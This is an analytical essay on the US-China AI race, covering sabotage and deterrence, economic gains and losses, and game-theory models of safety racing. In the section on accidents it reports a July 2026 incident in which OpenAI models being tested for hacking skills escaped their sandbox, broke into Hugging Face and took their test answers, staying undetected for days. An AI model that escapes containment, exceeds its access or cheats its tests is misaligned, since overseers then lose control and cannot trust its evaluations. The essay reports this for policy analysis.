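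Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the superpowers are already in this position, and that it could be stable if managed carefully. They recommend that governments make clear how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Such an agreement would be modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

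The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas automated AI research could take place in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers, so a government might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, so sabotage may only delay the leader.

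Nuclear weapons also protect the leader. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a project, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. China might take a similar risk if it were obvious that American AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat of sabotage therefore makes a quick victory less certain, but sabotage might not be attempted and might not work.

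#### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. Someone who favours a race must believe that superintelligence would be decisive in war and that other governments know this. But if China knows this, it will see an American project as a threat to its survival and try to steal the technology. If the theft succeeds, the American lead disappears, and if it fails, China has a reason to attack.

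They see three ways to avoid this dilemma, all unsatisfactory. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, so the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States might keep its project secret, but spies could learn a lot from its electricity use, supply chain and staff. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side would have time to be careful.

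The argument fits a government crash programme better than it fits the American AI industry. American companies are improving their models through ordinary commercial releases, none of which is an obvious occasion for an attack. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the wish to keep a general technological lead, which is closer to what Anthropic proposes. Beijing may not see the difference, though, because in Amodei's plan democracies would deny chips to their adversaries and make it increasingly unattractive to stay outside their coalition.

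Officials may also fail to see superintelligence coming until it is very close. Rendall and colleagues think many will dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely and make it easier for the leading country to pull ahead unopposed.

Katzke and Futerman's other two objections concern what happens if nobody interferes. First, only a sudden leap in AI would be decisive, since rivals could respond to gradual progress. But a sudden leap would also leave people the least time to learn how to control the AI. If its developers lost control of an AI stronger than any army, their own country would be defenceless too. Second, the few people who controlled such an AI would also have overwhelming power at home. A country that raced to protect its democracy could lose it to its own government or to a company. Amodei shares this concern and proposes legal limits on both governments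 and companies. It is doubtful that a country could put those limits in place during a race, because laws take time and secret projects escape public scrutiny.

#### Taiwan

Most of the chips behind American AI come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025), the China specialist Paul Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. He also fears attacks on data centres. He thinks the belief that the other side is ahead could be more dangerous than a real lead, because nobody will know exactly when a model counts as AGI.

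An attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American project that was nearly finished, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. It would also cut off the foreign chips that Chinese developers buy, smuggle and rent. An attack would make more sense in a longer contest, because China has its own chip factories, though they are limited. So the warning applies mainly to a race that Beijing expects to last for years. Even then, AI would be only one of many considerations in a decision to go to war.

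### When would the contest be close to zero-sum?

A contest for very powerful AI would come close to being zero-sum if all of these conditions held:

- Automated research produces a sudden leap worth years of ordinary progress, and the follower cannot make the same leap soon afterwards.
- The leader can keep its model from being stolen, or has so many more chips that theft hardly helps the follower.
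- The leader can turn its advantage into weapons or cyberattacks that prevent nuclear retaliation, and is confident enough to rely on them.
- The follower finds out too late to sabotage the project, or does not dare to.
- The leader keeps control of its AI. Otherwise both countries lose and the outcome is negative-sum.
- The leader cannot make a believable promise to leave the loser its security and a share of the benefits.

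The last condition receives the least attention. Both countries might prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a struggle in which either could lose everything, but the weaker one would have to trust the stronger to keep its word. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments, but nobody has shown how that would work between rivals who distrust each other's AI.

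## What does each country gain or lose when the other advances?

Each country mostly gains when the other's AI improves ordinary products, medicine or the security of software that both use. It mostly loses when the improvement goes into weapons, spying or cyberattacks. Accidents with AI agents can harm both countries, whichever one the agents come from.

### Consumers and businesses

The Harvard economist Jason Furman compares AI models with cars in the Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026). If engineers raise a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, racing drivers care, but everyone else would be just as happy with 100. Furman thinks AI may develop the same way, with fewer and fewer customers needing the best model. He also thinks the race is constant and has no finish line.

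If he is right, a Chinese model some months behind the frontier can still be useful to most Americans. Suppose an American company pays an American developer 1 million dollars a year for AI, of which 600,000 covers the developer's costs and 400,000 is profit. The company switches to a Chinese open-weight model that does the same work for 200,000 dollars. The company saves 800,000 dollars and the developer loses 400,000 in profit. The United States as a whole is 400,000 dollars better off, provided the developer's chips and staff find other work.

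Investors, however, could lose from lower prices. Furman says they have bet trillions of dollars on AI raising productivity and on AI companies profiting from it. If competition pushes prices down too far, he expects share prices to fall and some lenders to get into trouble, though he doesn't expect a repeat of the global financial crisis. The American economy has come to depend on this investment. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts economic growth in the first half of 2025 at only 0.1 per cent without spending on computer equipment and software. Chinese competition could therefore cost some Americans more as shareholders than it saves them as customers, although American developers also undercut each other.

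Furman himself treats the car comparison as an open question. Its weakness is that companies give AI longer and harder jobs as it improves, whereas drivers rarely find new uses for a faster car. Chinese models seem to be furthest behind on long tasks, so customers with such jobs may keep paying for the best model.

### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. He calls AI a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through a whole economy, as electricity did. In a South China Morning Post interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he points out that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it more widely than any other country. Even in the United States, productivity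 didn't rise until four decades after the first dynamo, because electrification needed other inventions, such as steam turbines.

Ding therefore expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades rather than a sprint to AGI, and he sets out a strategy for it in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*. He judges success by whether breakthroughs reach small businesses in places like Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

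Ding's argument doesn't make the contest positive-sum. He cares about adoption because it drives long-run growth, which gives a country military and political influence, and other countries' growth can reduce that influence. But his argument does change what a government should do, because keeping chips from China may slow Chinese adoption but doesn't help a factory in Iowa use AI.

It is unclear which country is ahead in adoption. CSIS compares three surveys:

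| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among respondents | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The disagreement comes partly from asking different questions, since a company can use AI even if few of its employees do. CSIS calculates that, given each country's population, Microsoft's percentages equal about 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese users.

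China also had about 2 million factory robots in 2024, five times as many as the United States, but many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI. The Stimson Center cites Chinese factories, ports and power grids as evidence that China is ahead. But Ding told the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR) that even older technologies such as cloud computing have spread very slowly outside China's big coastal cities. Both could be right, because a country can automate its largest ports while its small businesses lag behind.

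### Science and medicine

Science offers the clearest shared gains, because one country can use a discovery without leaving less of it for the other. If a Chinese laboratory used AI to find a cancer drug, American patients could take it once regulators approved it. An American company working on a similar drug might lose the patent and the profits, but patients would still be better off than if nobody had found the drug.

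Paul Triolo complains in The Cairo Review that the designers of American export controls almost never count such benefits, including those for climate science and green technology. He doesn't estimate their size, so they are hard to weigh against the security risks. Some biological knowledge is also dangerous. *The canary in the AI coal mine* (The Korea Times, 2026) warns that terrorists could use openly available models to develop biological weapons, which would threaten both countries.

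### Market share and technical standards

Market share is zero-sum by definition, and Chinese developers have found many users abroad. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models derived from them. It also says MiniMax earns roughly 70 per cent of its revenue from customers abroad who connect their own software to its models. Downloads are a poor measure of market share, because one user can download a model many times and Alibaba earns nothing directly from a free copy.

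A market leader in AI may not stay ahead for long. Google and Meta kept their dominance in search and social networking partly through network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Furman notes that people had to join Facebook if their friends were on it, whereas someone can use Claude even if all their friends use ChatGPT. An essay in Lawfare also finds few network effects in AI. Switching between Claude and ChatGPT is fairly easy so far, though switching models is probably harder for companies that have built their own software around one.

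The United States and China partly share an interest in technical standards, the rules that let products work together. If AI agents from both countries followed the same rules for exchanging messages, customers everywhere could use the agents together. But companies that write the rules can favour their own products, so the two countries compete mainly over whose companies write them.

Some of the profits also go to investors in the other country. CSIS cites a count of 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba's American shareholders may gain when it takes customers from an American company.

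### How knowledge crosses the border

Furman thinks it is almost impossible to stop AI knowledge from spreading. He expects Chinese developers to copy American discoveries and Americans to learn from Chinese ones, and thinks a country can protect "a small edge" at most. The simplest way for knowledge to spread is through published papers. For example, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design builds on work at Google, and anyone in the United States can read how DeepSeek improved it.

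Open-weight models let other countries use the model itself as well as the method behind it. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that many American start-ups build their products on the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen because of the models' performance and cost. CSIS points out that this complicates comparisons of adoption, since some of the American success depends on Chinese models.

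Unlike papers and models, researchers can usually work for only one country at a time. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States. They used an earlier sample of 675 authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. One hundred of them had earned their first degrees in China and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

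The study classifies institutions by headquarters location, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office would count as having stayed in the United States. It also covers only people who had already come to the United States by 2019, and fewer may be coming now. American institutions' share of sampled NeurIPS authors fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while the Chinese share rose from 11 to 28 per cent.

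*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) shows that DeepSeek benefited from American training. Of the DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China, and most of the 80 who had ever been affiliated with an American institution are now there too. These figures seem to contradict Carnegie's, but they don't show that most Chinese researchers leave the United States, because a study of a Chinese company's contributors will naturally include many people who chose China.

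Overall, the United States still seems to gain more from these movements of researchers. Qian reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.

A researcher who leaves can still benefit the country that trained them. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. The United States lost a talented researcher and now has another competitor, but American start-ups can build on the models his company publishes.

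### Military and intelligence use

Furman makes an exception for security. He thinks supporters of a race are at least partly right that a country's cyber and military capabilities matter only relative to its rival's, and he says the second-best model "just may not work" for these purposes.

A country can therefore grow richer and still become less secure. Suppose the American economy is worth 100 and the Chinese economy 80, and AI raises them to 110 and 96. Both countries are better off, but the American economy's lead has shrunk from 25 per cent to about 15 per cent. If both spend the same share of their income on defence, China can now afford a military closer in size to the American one. Ding (2023) made a similar distinction between growth and security when he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony mainly concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways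 AI could affect national security.

How much the United States loses also depends on how large a lead it wants. In a 2022 speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously aimed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, call this an explicit departure from earlier policy. Any Chinese advance that narrows the lead now counts as an American loss, whereas under the old aim China could advance without harming American interests as long as it stayed a couple of generations behind.

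A scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai argues in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the United States treats China's narrowing of the AI gap as a threat in itself and confuses losing an advantage with being attacked. He was responding partly to an October 2026 order requiring American civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems. China's Foreign Ministry also objected to the order, saying that the United States was stretching the concept of national security too far.

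Sullivan's words support the scholar's description, but American policy has been less consistent than he suggests, since Trump later agreed to sell H200 chips to China. The commentary also contains little about what Chinese security agencies might do with better AI. Triolo answers this concern by noting that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. That is only partly reassuring, because an army can download an open-weight model without dealing with its developer.

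Military competition isn't strictly zero-sum either. If both countries double the strength of their forces, neither gains an advantage and both have paid for it. Better intelligence can help both countries if it shows each government that the other is not preparing to attack.

### Cyberattack and defence

A better hacking model helps a country break into its rival's networks, and the rival bears the loss. A defender with a weaker model may overlook a flaw that the attacker's model can find, so small differences between models matter more in hacking than in most office work.

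Advances in cyber defence in one country can also help the other, because people in both use many of the same programs. When Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security bugs, they also protected Chinese users who installed the update. A government could reduce this benefit by keeping the flaws it finds secret so that it can exploit them.

Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 give criminals better tools, and Chinese and American companies are equally exposed to criminals. Publishing such a model also helps network defenders, so the overall effect depends on whether they fix flaws faster than attackers find them.

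### Accidents with AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of models it was testing for hacking skills. It had switched off many of their safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a computer system meant to isolate them from the internet. According to The Korea Times, the models escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Nobody detected the intrusion for days, though the article says it caused no serious harm.

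Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face too, so an American company's accident affected a website that both countries rely on. The Fudan scholar similarly writes in Global Times that such risks don't depend on which country's company made the model. Furman, who visited China in May 2026, found sincere concern about AI safety there.

A small AI accident can help a competitor if customers leave the company responsible. A larger one could damage banks or power grids in both countries, and neither would gain much from the other's embarrassment.

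### What do restrictions cost?

Export controls cost both countries money. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), which supports the controls, says Chinese founders describe them as the main constraint on their companies, ahead of shortages of money or engineers.

American and allied companies lose sales. Triolo puts the cost of disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars across the industry, including chip designers such as Nvidia, makers of chipmaking machines such as ASML of the Netherlands, and South Korean memory companies. He doesn't explain how he got this figure. It may also overstate the loss in years when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it cannot sell in China. Triolo is also concerned about a longer-lasting effect, that lower revenue leaves these companies less to spend on research.

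China has retaliated by restricting materials that foreign manufacturers need. In July 2023 it was planning controls on metals used in semiconductors. Jake Sullivan called the plan self-defeating because it would push other countries to find new suppliers (Czuczka, 2023, *Jake Sullivan calls China’s limits on chip metals a ‘self-defeating’ move*). Critics make the same argument about American chip controls.

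By May 2025 China had also restricted rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors. Triolo expected the restrictions to cause production stoppages at electric car makers in the short term and costly rebuilding of whole supply chains outside China in the long term. According to Cohen's *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, both governments had relaxed some of their restrictions by February 2026. But the November rule on rented chips tightened American restrictions again.

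Each country is paying to build industries that the other already has. China is developing chip factories that produce fewer usable chips than foreign ones, while Western countries are looking for new sources of minerals that China already supplies. This duplication is wasteful while trade continues, but it is also insurance, because a country with its own supply is harder to threaten. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), a guest article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, argues that successful countries have usually combined domestic industries with selective openness to foreign ones.

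Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on what a government values. If it would cost the United States 10 billion dollars and China 30 billion, an official who cares only about American wealth should oppose it, but one who cares mainly about relative power might support it even though both countries would end up poorer.

The table gives the main effect in each field. These are judgements rather than measurements, and several fields contain more than one effect.

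| Field | What one country's progress or policy does to the other | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer and business use | Brings cheaper and better products, but reduces competitors' profits | Shared gain |
| Science and medicine | Produces discoveries and treatments that both can use | Shared gain |
| Market share and technical standards | Takes customers and influence over the rules | Rivalry |
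| Military and intelligence use | Weakens its relative position, even if both grow richer | Rivalry |
| Cyberattack | Exposes its networks | Rivalry |
| Cyber defence | Repairs software that both use | Shared gain |
| Accidents with AI agents | Can damage systems in both countries | Shared loss |
| Trade restrictions | Cause lost sales, shortages and duplicated industries | Shared loss |

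## Why might rivals race when both would prefer to slow down?

Rivals may race even though both would be better off slowing down, because neither can count on the other to slow down too. A race between two countries is therefore not necessarily zero-sum. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how very different interests can produce the same race.

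### Four games that can end in a race

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each choose whether to race or to slow down. Slowing down means accepting some delay to leave time for safety work. Each cell in the tables below gives the value of an outcome to the United States, then its value to China. The numbers are invented.

If the two countries care only about who leads, they are in a zero-sum game:

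| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two countries' values always add up to 4, so one can gain only what the other loses. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, since it gets 4 instead of 2 if China slows and 2 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true of China, so both race and get 2 each, the same as if both had slowed down.

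In a prisoner's dilemma, racing also costs both countries something, such as a higher risk of accidents:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each. But in this game, they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Both countries also race in the zero-sum game, so an observer cannot tell from their racing which game they are playing.

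In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each country would rather slow down together than race alone:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country now wants to do whatever the other does. If the United States thinks China will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to it on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is the better choice only if 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3. If the United States puts the probability at 60 per cent, slowing down is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. If China reasons the same way, both race and get 2 instead of 4.

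The last game, chicken, takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A race between both countries is now the worst outcome for each of them:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each country wants to race if the other slows down and to slow down if the other races. With these numbers, racing is the better choice if the probability that the other country will slow down is above 1/2. A country that is more confident its rival will slow down therefore has more reason to race, whereas in the assurance game it would have more reason to slow down. Each country also has a reason to appear unable to stop. If both try this and neither gives way, both race, which is the worst outcome for each.

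### Which game are the two countries playing?

A country's answers to two questions narrow down the game it is in.

| Would it race if the other slowed down? | Would it slow down if the other raced? | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Zero-sum game or prisoner's dilemma |
| No | No | Assurance game |
| Yes | Yes | Chicken |
| No | Yes | None of the four: it slows down regardless |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a zero-sum game if racing harms both countries. If hurried development caused no accidents and wasted no money, the two countries would gain nothing by slowing down together. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face suggests that haste harms both.

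A prisoner's dilemma also requires that leading be worth the danger, which it could be if a lead brought large and lasting power and a country could race in secret or win before its rival responded. An assurance game is more likely if the main danger to a country comes from its own AI, because a government that expected to lose control of a hastily built superintelligence would gain little from building one first. The countries are in a game of chicken if a race between them would probably end in catastrophe, but a country that didn't race while its rival did could tolerate the result, for example because its nuclear weapons still protected it.

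Most of these facts are in dispute, so officials in the same government may believe they are in different games. The countries themselves may also be in different games. Beijing's decision to keep out Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that it can tolerate being behind for several years, whereas American officials often describe losing the lead as unacceptable. If the United States had the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and China those of the assurance game, the United States would race whatever China did. China would expect this and race too, even though it would slow down if it expected the United States to.

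### What makes slowing down worthwhile?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition for cooperation. A player should slow down if

p × (both slow) + (1 − p) × (slow alone) > p × (race alone) + (1 − p) × (both race),

where each bracket stands for the value of that outcome to the player. Outside games like chicken, five things make this more likely to hold: more trust that the other side will slow down, a larger benefit from slowing down together, a smaller loss from slowing down alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse result if both race.

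In the assurance game above, the required probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 if slowing down together were worth 5 instead of 4, slowing down alone 1 instead of 0, racing alone 2 instead of 3, or racing together 1 instead of 2. Governments therefore don't need complete trust to slow down. For example, a country that could quickly detect cheating and catch up would lose less by slowing down alone, so it could accept a greater chance that its rival would cheat.

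Trust can also reinforce itself, as can distrust. If one side visibly becomes more willing to cooperate, the other has more reason to cooperate too. Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is generally easier when the players meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. Very rapid progress would weaken this incentive, since a country that expects to win soon has little to fear from later retaliation. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models how competitors' behaviour changes over time, also finds that the time needed to reach AI supremacy is crucial.

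Askell and two colleagues, all of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote about competition between companies. They suggest that drug companies don't compete by skimping on safety because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. No regulator or court has comparable power over the United States and China. But Askell and colleagues point out that rivals can cooperate on safety and still compete. Two countries could agree on tests that every powerful model must pass while each tries to build the best one.

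### How much safety can the leader afford?

The payoff tables treat racing as a yes-or-no choice, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up.

Each team has a given ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

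Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader's ability is greater by D (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its AI will then work with a probability of almost s − D, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

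s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

To keep its lead, the leader must choose a safety level no higher than D/e. If D is at least e, it can choose full safety and still keep its lead.

With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, that level rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. Suppose that at this lower enmity the leader chose 0.9 instead. The follower could win with a safety level just below 0.6, and its payoff would also be just below 0.6, compared with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it let the leader win. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 either way and would gain nothing by undercutting.

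At that point the leader gets 0.6 and the follower 0.3. Both would do better if the follower stayed out and the leader took every precaution, which would give them 1 and 0.5. But once the leader had chosen full safety, the follower could break its promise to stay out and win with a safety level of almost 0.7. The leader expects this, so it takes fewer precautions from the start. The two teams end up with a 40 per cent chance of disaster even though the contest is positive-sum.

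The contest is not zero-sum even at an enmity of 1, because the follower gets 0 whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster. Extra safety therefore helps the leader without making the follower worse off.

Under the formula, a policy that widens the lead can also backfire. If export controls increased the lead, D, from 0.3 to 0.4 but the resentment they caused raised e from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.5 instead of 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured D or e for the United States and China.

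### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when teams know only their own ability, and when they know no team's ability, not even their own. The table shows the percentage chance of disaster from their formulas, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
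|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 25 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Only its own | 50 | 33 | 75 | 58 |
| Everyone's | 52 | 30 | 75 | 54 |

A team takes the fewest risks when it doesn't know its own ability, because it cannot tell whether cutting corners is necessary or enough to win. A laboratory could be in this position even if it knows its staff and budget well, since it may not know how hard powerful AI is to build.

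Letting two teams know each other's abilities makes a race between them slightly more dangerous at an enmity of 1 and slightly safer at 0.5. Teams of low ability are tempted to take risks when abilities are secret, and teams that can see a rival close behind are tempted to take them when abilities are known.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. That could reduce competition within each country, but Beijing might see a merger of all American laboratories as the crash programme it fears.

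In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Two equally able teams with any enmity at all would therefore give up safety completely. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the result partly a matter of luck. In their model, a state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

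where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95 per cent chance if m is 10. As m becomes very large, the formula D/e returns.

Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. If a little extra speed hardly changes the chance of winning, states have little reason to sacrifice safety for it. The finding about openness also depends on how decisive small leads are, which m measures. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below. AI research still depends a good deal on luck and rivals soon catch up, so m may be low. If it is, published comparisons of American and Chinese models could make the race safer.

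The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built missiles. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think honest and believable information might have prevented the race. They chose such cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it independently.

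The researchers also consider a case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This is probably closer to AI, since developers in both countries keep releasing models. In this case, both states invest less in safety, because taking precautions slows a state down while its rival shares the benefit.

### Is a close race more dangerous?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an open race, danger grows as the follower gets closer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, instead models states that can wait and learn, and finds that a close race can sometimes be safer as a result.

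In the model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without risk.

The behavior of a state that is behind depends on how much it fears losing and how likely it is to win. It waits if it has almost no chance, but it may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand if it has a fair chance and enmity is high. In that case, catching up can make it more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. But when enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the follower uses a risky technology only after it has caught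 up.

China's leading developers are only months behind, so China is a fairly capable follower. If Beijing feared an American victory enough, the model implies it could take greater risks while behind than it would if the two countries were level. A policy that slowed China down might persuade it to give up, or might put it in the position where taking risks is most tempting. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results as a general reason to widen or narrow such gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better. In the least dangerous outcomes the model allows, less enmity never increases the risk.

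Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful technology if the chance of a disaster at each attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both can hold back and wait. Safety research that reduced the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the total risk, because the states would start using a technology they had avoided. Further improvements would reduce the risk again. The researchers suggest that this could happen with fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held back partly for fear of terrible mistakes.

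A leader can also try to keep its rival out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when being first is very valuable, the pact works only for some gaps between leader and follower.

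### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) discuss the dangers of describing AI development as a race and of actually racing, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the idea of an AI arms race rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates significant new risks.

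In the assurance game, talk of an unavoidable race could cause one. Suppose each country thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will slow down. Slowing down then has an expected payoff of 2.8, compared with 2.7 for racing, so both slow down. If such talk lowers their estimate to 60 per cent, racing has the higher expected payoff, so both race. Each country then sees the other racing and concludes that the race was unavoidable.

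The effect depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would race whatever anyone said, while in chicken, a convincing promise to race might persuade the other country to slow down. Warnings that China is determined to race can also be true, in which case an American government that ignored the evidence would slow down alone and get the worst result in the table.

Talk can also change how bad losing seems. Transformer quotes Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He may rank it first only because he considers an AI disaster unlikely. But if officials came to see losing to China as being as bad as a disaster, their enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model would be 1. If the rival felt the same way, a leader ahead by 0.3 could maintain only half as much safety as at an enmity of 0.5.

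### What do these models leave out?

The models treat each country as a single player, but labs also compete with others in their own country. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google. A lab could therefore keep neglecting safety even if its government trusted Beijing completely.

They also assume a finish line, which AI may not have. Askell and colleagues note that companies in a perpetual race would still have a reason to hurry when the gap between them was small. A country that fell behind in such a race should be less desperate than in one with a finish line, but no victory would end the pressure to hurry.

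Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. But some safety work improves a product, since customers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. Safety and performance conflict more over precautions that customers don't notice, such as months of testing before release.

Perhaps most importantly, the players in these models know how dangerous their technology is. Real governments and developers disagree about this, and a developer that believes its AI is safe may take a large risk without meaning to. Askell and colleagues point out that cautious companies then have less reason to hold back, because they expect less cautious ones to go ahead. Better evidence about the dangers could therefore change the two countries' choices even if they trusted each other no more.

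## Has competition weakened safety practice in the two countries?

American developers have weakened some of their safety promises and given competition as a reason, but there is less evidence that they now take fewer precautions. Chinese developers publish little about catastrophic risks, and tests have found their models easier to misuse than American ones. Nobody has shown that the rivalry between the two countries is the main reason for either group's behavior.

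### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic used to describe the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment.

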